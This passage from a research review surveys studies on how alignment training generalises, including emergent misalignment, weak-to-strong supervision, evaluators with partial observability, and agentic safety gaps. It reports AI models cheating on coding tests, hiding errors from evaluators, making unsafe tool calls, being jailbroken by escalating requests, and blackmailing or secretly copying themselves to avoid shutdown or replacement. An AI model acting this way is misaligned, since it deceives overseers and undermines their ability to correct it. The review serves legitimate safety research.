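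The amplification tests are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model is playing a character, because people labelled the feature after reading the passages that activated it most. Several other influential features appeared to represent sarcasm, and different training sets produced different mixtures of features and bad behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, warn that the persona account may be more correlational than mechanistic. They discuss forgetting as another possible contributor, in which further training overwrites safety training and older behavior returns. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question on an online chemistry forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as the persona account would suggest,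 but the upvoted ones caused some too. Character selection alone doesn't easily explain the upvoted result, because it isn't obvious why popular chemistry answers would point to a bad character. Forgetting might explain it, since it could happen with almost any new data.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original model before any assistant training. Across individual questions, the two sets of harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. Earlier training therefore seems to influence where the harm appears, but the new data also matter. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.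 Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the task equally well and stayed much better behaved.

Another result fits character selection better than forgetting. Wichers and co-authors found in 2025 that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later, once the instruction was removed. Someone who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for it may not be malicious, so code written on request is weaker evidence of bad character.

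### Whether good behaviour spreads too

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of generalisation in the opposite direction. The OpenAI researchers listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, from medicine and law to creative writing, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. Many involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so a refusal or a generically helpful answer wouldn't be enough.

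The researchers then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard training data, and the other had 5% of that data replaced with the new conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. The more important comparison used 53 evaluations that other researchers and OpenAI teams had built independently, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. A further model had its 5% drawn only from health conversations, and the researchers tested it on 19 evaluations outside health:

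| Domains in the 5% | Evaluations improved | Significant improvements | Significant declines | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 points |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 points |

The health-only result is the stronger evidence of transfer because a conversation about medication has little obvious connection with cheating on code, while the full set of domains includes AI research and alignment, which is close to what many of the evaluations test. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the health-trained model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a test of general misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but this increase was not statistically significant. Another model, trained without any health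 or science conversations, made gains on health evaluations similar to those of the model trained on all 12 domains.

Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, even though these rewards applied to only a small part of the training data. When the researchers kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the ten improved significantly. The improvement therefore depended on rewarding the traits, not just on including the new conversations.

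Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on all 12 domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the standard model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where both models answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 evaluations tested the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061. The gain almost disappeared on the evaluations of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. Excluding refusals makes the gains beyond the trained traits smaller, but it may also remove real improvements, because refusing can be the right response.

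The models might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real production traffic, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of these. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the improvement therefore extends to realistic requests, though it may be smaller there.

OpenAI trained both models and built some of the evaluations, and language models did much of the grading, even where physicians had written the criteria. The study's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs. The trait-trained model was also better at some tasks that have little to do with good character, such as a difficult software engineering benchmark, where the score rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. This is reassuring about whether trait training weakens other abilities,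 but it suggests that the two models differed in more than their traits.

The study gives only limited support to the idea that a single good character lies behind all these behaviours. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If one trait largely determined the scores, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on the others. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after the researchers adjusted for general ability. Both correlations are higher than chance would produce, and a single factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with at most about 21% expected by chance. The evaluations do seem to share something, but much of the variation is specific to each one.

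### Whether the improvement persists

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the trained behaviour would survive attempts to undo it. In one test, they instructed the models before each conversation to act as bad medical advisers. The standard model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructing the models to be careful medical advisers raised both scores by about 0.09. The trait-trained model was therefore harder to push towards bad behaviour but no less responsive to good instructions.

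In a harsher test, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which the earlier experiments had shown could cause misalignment in other domains. These were the falls in score:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
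| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other domains. It behaved more like the car adviser who gives bad advice about cars but is decent about everything else.

The comparison doesn't show that the trait training was responsible, because the other model in this test hadn't been through reinforcement learning, and a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this. A fair test would apply the same bad advice to the standard model from their main experiment.

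### Deep values and surface preferences

A model can apply what it learned in training to many new domains even when it learned the wrong thing. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to work in family medicine. An assistant trained on these choices could learn that the patient wants family doctors, and so recommend one who doesn't explain things well over a specialist who does.

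*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model attributes a user's choices to a value or to a surface feature that coincides with it. Each prompt contains 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI systems. The user always chooses the system with a particular value and a particular surface feature, such as a formal system that avoids harm over an informal one that corrects past errors. The final question swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an informal system that avoids harm or a formal one that corrects errors. The benchmark uses 11 values, including justice, fidelity and tradition, and 20 surface preferences that people had rated as shallow.

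Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how often models followed the value. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta did so 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from random choice. Larger models did slightly worse overall. Showing 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, as we should expect, because every additional choice contained the same coincidence. Similarly, delivery rounds without breakages could not show how bad a breakage was, however many there were.

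A score below chance means the models leaned towards the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the cause unclear. When they told the models which values the options represented, the models matched them accurately, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. The models probably favored the surface feature because formality is easier to see in a description than a value such as fidelity, which takes some interpretation.

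But choosing the surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples support both explanations equally. Someone who always picks the formal system may simply like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based choice isn't always the reasonable prediction. In their validation study, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so the result doesn't show how often they would have worked it out from the examples. The nine models were also from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

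### Whether these results conflict

In the OpenAI study, models extended good behaviour from medicine to code, while in the benchmark they couldn't extend a user's values from one choice to the next. The difference may come from how the researchers set up the judgements. OpenAI's criteria described each trait directly and rewarded it in varied situations, so a model that learned only a surface feature would often lose points. Ashkinaze and colleagues paired the surface feature with the value in every example, so a model was never penalised for relying on the feature.

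The studies also differ in that OpenAI trained a model and measured how it behaved, whereas the benchmark tested whether a model, without further training, could predict someone else's choice from examples in a prompt. A model could have a dependable character and still be poor at predicting other people's choices, or the reverse.

If character selection works, it should help most with values that people share and least with the unsettled trade-offs described earlier. Most characters that people consider good are honest and avoid needless harm, so a model that adopts such a character will probably do the same. But decent people disagree about whether preventing harm matters more than correcting past mistakes, so selecting a good character doesn't determine how a particular user ranks the two.

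The benchmark is still a reason for caution about OpenAI's result, because some surface feature could have accompanied good behaviour throughout the training. Increased refusal is one candidate, though the comparison without refusals suggests it explains only part of the gain. A more direct experiment would combine the two designs by rewarding honesty only in conversations where the honest answer was also hedged, then testing the model where an honest answer had to be blunt. A model that still hedged would have learned the surface feature, even if it had improved on many other evaluations.

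### When more reward training makes desires worse

Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that reward training can spoil good desires as well as create them. His subject is a future "brain-like" AI that would learn continuously through reinforcement, not today's language models. Such a system would update its beliefs through one learning process, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and its desires through another, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

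The second process keeps bringing the system's desires closer to its reward function, including any mistakes in it. If the reward depends on human approval, the system may eventually want to force people to approve, for example by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. One remedy is to stop updating the desires while they are still good, but that leads to the problems he calls under-sculpting.

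One such problem is that the system's final desires depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes is more worried about what happens to vague concepts in unfamiliar situations. Suppose developers have fixed "human flourishing" as one of the system's desires, and a new technology then promotes some parts of flourishing at the expense of others. A person would think it over and consult their own moral reactions. The system would have the concept without those reactions, so it might choose almost at random or stop caring about the concept.

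Byrnes also doubts that a system would learn good desires first. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" sooner than "don't be misleading", because being caught leads directly to visible annoyance. In that case, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire. He sees more promise in blocking only certain updates. On his account, people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when others are absent, even if nobody would notice them being selfish. He doesn't claim to have a plan for building this into a machine.

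One reader objected that Claude can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and training on written principles. This reader also thought much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, since people lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting. Byrnes replied that current language models are "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people, and conceded he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly. But he expects reinforcement learning to matter more over time and a different kind of AI to eventually do without imitation. He also argues that success on science-fiction cases proves little, because the internet is full of science fiction.

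Another reader thought Byrnes gave compassion too much credit for good behavior, since people also behave well because others catch and punish those who don't. Byrnes agreed, and said he needed compassion only as proof that such a motive is possible. Another objection was that even a sincere dislike of misleading people might not be enough. Someone who hates the smell of a passageway on the way to work can wear a mask and keep using it. Similarly, a system with strong long-term goals could find a way to mislead people that didn't trigger its dislike.

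The experiments on language models partly support each side. OpenAI's trait training shows that reinforcement learning can improve behaviour well beyond the cases it rewards, so more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a grader that rewarded wrong answers shows that the same method can spread harm just as widely. Most real rewards fall between these extremes, because developers intend them to be good but make some mistakes. Of these experiments, the closest to that situation is the one where a model became more deceptive after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, which is the kind of change Byrnes expects from a flawed reward.

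His argument also suggests that persistence isn't always good. He avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them, and he expects a capable system to similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires. That would protect good desires but also stop developers from correcting bad ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise warn that methods for entrenching a good character could lock in a harmful one.

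## Training on cases people can judge for cases they cannot

OpenAI's researchers trained a model on medical conversations and tested it on code, and people or trusted models could grade its behaviour in both fields. It is harder to know what a model will do in cases that nobody can grade, and these cases are not a random sample.

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor reviews 1,000 of 2,000 recorded rounds, chosen at random. If the reward model is right about 95% of a held-back sample of the reviewed rounds, it is probably right about 95% of the unreviewed ones too. If she instead skips every round that is too long, too technical or partly out of the camera's view, the reward model may still be right about 95% of the rounds she reviews. But that figure is weak evidence about the rounds she skips, which include any in which the robot damages a parcel off camera.

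Labelling the difficult rounds anyway may not help. More labels average out random errors, but if the supervisor approves every round in which the robot hid damage, extra labels will only train the reward model to score hidden damage as acceptable.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study this problem with existing models. They trained a small language model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

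$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied every one of the small model's labels, right or wrong, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

A student can beat its supervisor because it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training. The labels then only have to indicate which task the developers want. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family:

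| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
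| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The poor result on reward modelling matters most here because human judgements enter training through the reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

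The training objective is part of the difficulty because it rewards the student for imitating the weak supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. In practice, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, reaches a similar conclusion through bounds in which the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training for too long.

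Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. The students' earlier training had not taught them to predict small models' mistakes, whereas a model trained on human text can predict human mistakes well. The students' training text also probably included human-level examples of many of the tasks, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

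More recently, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained student reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 on another. Penalising students for moving too far from their original internal representations gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a helpfulness dataset it had not trained on.

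In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. The paper reports gains on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. A supervisor may be able to spot a flaw in an answer without being able to solve the problem or judge the whole answer. But this kind of criticism is little help with flaws the supervisor can't see.

### Easy questions and hard ones

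Developers could also collect correct labels for easy cases only, and hope that the model extends them to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They measured performance on the hard questions and calculated

$$\frac{\text{trained on easy data} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard data} - \text{untrained}}$$

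The result was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data can be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and experts make more mistakes on them. The benefit may shrink when the difficulty gap between the easy and hard questions is large enough.

This ratio measures improvement from the strong model's score without training, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's score. If the large model in the example above would have scored 70% without training, weak supervision added only 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%, although the PGR was 50%. The rest of the apparent recovery was ability the model already had.

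*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a mathematical model fine-tuned to write out solutions performed worse when it moved from easy training problems to hard tests, and also when it moved from hard to easy. The mismatch in difficulty therefore seems to cause some of the loss. Easy problems were still useful in reinforcement learning, where training on hard problems alone did much worse than training on easy problems or on both.

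All these experiments needed an answer key for the hard cases, so the cases were hard for only some people. The experiments can't directly test what happens when nobody has the answers.

### Why recovered accuracy is not recovered alignment

Suppose a supervisor judges 80% of replies correctly and the ceiling is 100%. Two students each reach 90%, so each has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50%. One student makes small, scattered mistakes, while the other makes all its mistakes by giving high ratings to replies that conceal a failure. A policy trained against the second student would learn to conceal failures. The two students have the same PGR because it depends only on the number of mistakes, not on where they occur or how much harm they do. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train a policy on them, and left the effect of optimisation to future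 work.

The ceiling has a similar limitation because, for reward modelling, it came from a model trained on people's own preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would match human judgement, including any blind spots.

The ratio can also be misleading when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If they are 0.1 points apart, a gain of 1.5 points gives a PGR of 1,500%. Le and colleagues report values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. The method that scored 1,537.5% did well on its own harmlessness dataset, but its transfer to another dataset was slightly negative.

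### Seeing only part of an outcome

Sometimes the evaluator is competent but can't see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. They assume that she has beliefs about what could have produced the log, and judges it by the average value of those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

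Here s is what actually happened, o is the log it produced, B is the probability she assigns to each explanation s′, and G is the true value of that explanation. Ordinary reward learning treats her feedback as a judgement of s itself, so it learns G_obs and trains the assistant to produce whatever looks best to her.

Suppose a failed installation loses 5 points, hiding the error message loses 1 more, and not attempting the installation loses none. A hidden failure and no attempt leave the same log, which doesn't mention the installation. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log conceals a failure, it estimates a loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. This is less than the 5 points lost for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

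If she thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log means hidden errors, she counts it as a loss of 5.4 points, and the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. But an assistant that sensibly skips a hopeless installation now gets the same bad mark, so it learns to attempt the installation and let it fail visibly.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the reference policy and makes people overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, in which a policy reduces people's underestimates at the cost of true value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a suboptimal policy that reward learning chooses over a truly optimal one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal policy. The proof assumes that each outcome always produces the same observation.

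Designers who know what the evaluator believes can correct for it by attributing her feedback to the possibilities she had in mind. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated evaluator. In the last two, a successful installation is silent by default, and the assistant can add a long log that the evaluator would rather not read:

| Case | Ordinary reward learning | With her beliefs modelled |
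| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of success, 50% suspicion of hidden errors | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion of hidden errors | Attempts the installation | Skips it, which is best |
| Even chance of success, 90% trust that silence means success | Skips the installation | Installs quietly, which is best |
| Even chance of success, 10% trust that silence means success | Installs with the long log | Installs quietly, which is best |

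The correction failed in the first case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error. Her feedback therefore reveals only the average value of these two possibilities. If she thinks them equally likely, values of 5 and 5 fit her feedback as well as 15 and −5, so the true values remain ambiguous. The second case also had some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. They prove that modelling her beliefs recovers the true values, up to a constant, exactly when there is no such ambiguity, as in the last two cases. Small errors in the model of her beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values.

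Nobody could write down an evaluator's probabilities for every possible sequence of events in a real task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore represents her beliefs as a list of features she thinks are present. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If designers knew the evaluators believed this, they could credit the evaluators' approval to grasping. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply the features, but they haven't tested the idea. Such a model would need to represent what the evaluator believed even when her belief was false, and designers would also have to check that it did.

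### Judging the parts but not the whole

Another approach is to split long tasks into pieces that people can judge. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a planning model to do the splitting. A human-level AI, regularly updated to follow people's current values, solves and judges each piece. The planner puts the pieces together, and a separate program checks that the result is correct. The proposal depends on "part-to-complete generalisation", the hypothesis that a planner rewarded for good parts will also combine them in ways people would approve of.

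Their example is an agent that books a restaurant for a group. It has three subtasks: ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that suits everyone, and book a table. The code for each subtask is harmless on its own. A good plan runs the subtasks in that order, asking every guest first. A bad plan books every restaurant the guests mention before looking for one that suits everyone, so five guests who name three restaurants each would lead to 15 bookings. A judge who sees only the individual subtasks would approve both plans, and both might also pass a final check that the group has a table.

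Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how a planner can combine the pieces. A ban on loops inside other loops would rule out this plan, but it would also exclude useful ones, and a single loop could still book each guest's first choice and leave the group with up to five tables. They also suggest making the pieces nearly as complex as a human-level judge can follow, so that less of the logic is in the combination. Finally, they suggest having the judge assess a summary of the whole plan, which would help only if the summary mentioned the extra bookings.

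They argue that having to satisfy many separate checks makes loopholes harder to exploit. The restaurant example is evidence against relying on this, because the bad plan uses the same approved pieces as the good one. They present the hypothesis as something to test, and they report no experiments.

### Telling a model how it was judged

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed judgements in the training data but describe the evaluator to the model. They label each training example with how the evaluator judged it. After training, they give the model a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping it will act accordingly.

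In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, they gave it the label "UNBIASED". A second model trained without labels, and a third with shuffled labels. Another language model graded whether each model treated opposing sides even-handedly:

| Model | Even-handed |
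| --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Original model, with no biased training | 82.0% |

The labels therefore undid almost half the damage from the biased articles. The original model refused more often, but a developer with a choice would do better to avoid the biased data.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and determined the basic reward:

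| | Model says "incorrect" | Model says "correct" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User is wrong | 1 | s |
| User is right | 0 | 1 or s, whichever is larger |

When the label described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for the model trained without labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These averages combine six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label and three in which it stayed sycophantic.

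Both tests are easier than supervising work that people can't judge. The four political viewpoints lie on either side of the unbiased one, so the model could aim for the middle. In the arithmetic test, honesty was rewarded more than flattery whenever s was below 1, and the labels indicated when this was so. The model had therefore already practised honesty under the stricter evaluators. A harder test would reward flattery over honesty throughout training, then measure whether the model is honest when asked to be. The method also requires developers to describe what is wrong with their evaluators, which they can't do for mistakes they haven't noticed. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept.

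### Relying on AI to do alignment research

Developers could have each generation of AI systems work out how to align the next. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan relies on the same uncertain generalisation from cases people can judge to cases they cannot. They assume that the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, but warn that these systems could still produce a convincing but mistaken report that the next system is safe.

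The argument starts from research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what an honesty test shows about a system's behaviour outside the test. If people train AI systems to do this research by approving their work, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. The systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, produce more work than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

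Combining results is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would clear any system if it were false. Then the chance is at least 5%, even if each study reports its findings correctly. AI researchers that had the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

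In other sciences, later experiments usually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the decisive experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. They see two main ways to train AI systems for research tasks people can't judge. One is to train them on similar tasks people can judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But developers can't check whether this skill carries over to designing better tests unless they can already recognise a better test. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, as in the restaurant proposal. Some of the pieces would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't properly account for errors that the pieces share.

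Supporters of automation reply that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement on tasks that can't be checked, as models' skill at writing seems to suggest. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned it from direct feedback. Supporters also argue that each generation of models need only be slightly more capable than the one checking it. Burns and colleagues' experiments with intermediate models are a rough test of this. Small steps helped with chess, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

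Human researchers also make mistakes that go undetected, and the argument doesn't establish how much more often AI researchers would make them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or with research projects completed after a model's training data ends. Agents already optimise PGR as a research target, so researchers could also use such studies to check whether a method that raises PGR produces conclusions that experts accept.

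## How much alignment carries over to deployment

Alignment survives deployment if a system still meets the standards it learned in training when it works in new settings, carries out long tasks, is trained further and encounters rare cases. Suppose the courier company trains a language model to answer customers, and the model learns not to reveal home addresses to strangers. The company then gives the model tools for looking up addresses and dispatching delivery robots. The model should refuse a suspicious lookup as reliably as it refused to type out an address. It should still refuse on the 900th step of a day's work, and after the company has trained it to dispatch parcels faster. It should also direct the robots appropriately in a rare event such as a fire alarm. A model can do well in some of these situations and badly in others.

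### From refusing to acting

Safety training in conversation can fail to carry over to autonomous tasks. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors studied models that learned to cheat in the environments a developer uses for real reinforcement learning. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the cheating led to broader misbehaviour, both on safety tests and in realistic autonomous tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, write that standard training on human feedback then made a misaligned model behave well in conversational tests but not in autonomous tasks. A developer who tested only conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that helped.

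Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for the same gap in five openly available models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. One version of each request was plain chat. Another gave the model tools, such as placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record, and the last added the kind of pressure people use to get round a model's rules. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval. The table covers the version with tools but no added pressure. Its last three columns count only harmful requests that the model had refused in chat:

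| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all instructions | Unsafe calls, neutral instructions | Unsafe calls, safety reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe tool calls. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is limited evidence of safety because it also tended not to use tools for harmless requests. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

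Some of the gap may come from differences in wording, since the tool versions named specific tools. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar gap in current frontier models that control robots, though it used one wording per task and few trials in each condition.

To find out why refusals don't carry over, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts. The average difference between the two gave a signal that earlier research had linked to refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. When one unsafe run was compared with one safe run, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls,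 depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call. Developers could therefore use the signal as a warning of risky calls, but strengthening it is a crude way to make agents safe.

More refusal training in text sometimes improves models' decisions about whether to use a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot experiment whose training data contained no tool calls. In three cases, the models' new refusals carried over to these decisions without disrupting the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested. The same method did not work cleanly on every model, and each result came from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

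### What questionnaires miss

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, stores its notes and turns its output into actions. Anyone who judges an agent's safety from these answers has to assume that they match the model's behaviour in any scaffold people might use and any situation it might face.

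In one example, a questionnaire describes a model that learns its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. The questionnaire points out that the model could secretly copy itself and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see an email about a new model among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about research papers. It would have to notice that the email concerned its own future and that it could copy itself, then carry out the plan in small steps, many of which would look harmless on their own. A model that answers the explicit question correctly might not recognise the moral problem when nobody points it out.

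Questionnaires also usually test one answer at a time, while agents may take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on one step in 1,000, independently of the other steps. A questionnaire with 100 items would have a 90% chance of finding no violations, but a task of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of including at least one. In practice, the steps aren't independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models make more mistakes when their earlier replies contain mistakes, and that attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules succeed more often in longer conversations. One method that gradually escalates its requests worked 56% of the time against GPT-4.

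Some of their other evidence is about ability rather than values. A simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this doesn't show that it makes a model more willing to do harm. The studies where models refused a request in chat but carried it out as agents are more relevant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody yet knows how large the gap generally is.

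The argument also extends to training, since developers mostly reward models for single replies to short prompts. Training a model inside a scaffold should help, but other companies will put the model into their own scaffolds, so good behaviour in the developer's scaffold may not be enough.

### Training on reasons

Two studies from 2026 suggest that text alone can improve an agent's behaviour if it shows the model how to think through hard cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test called agentic misalignment. In one of the test's fictional scenarios, a model reading a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

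The researchers considered whether their safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, whether the model might have picked it up from training on other tasks, or whether the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety data consisted of conversations without tools, and in an unfamiliar setting the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human text, including stories about dangerous AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a smaller version of the company's alignment training in which the rate of misalignment fell only slightly before levelling off.

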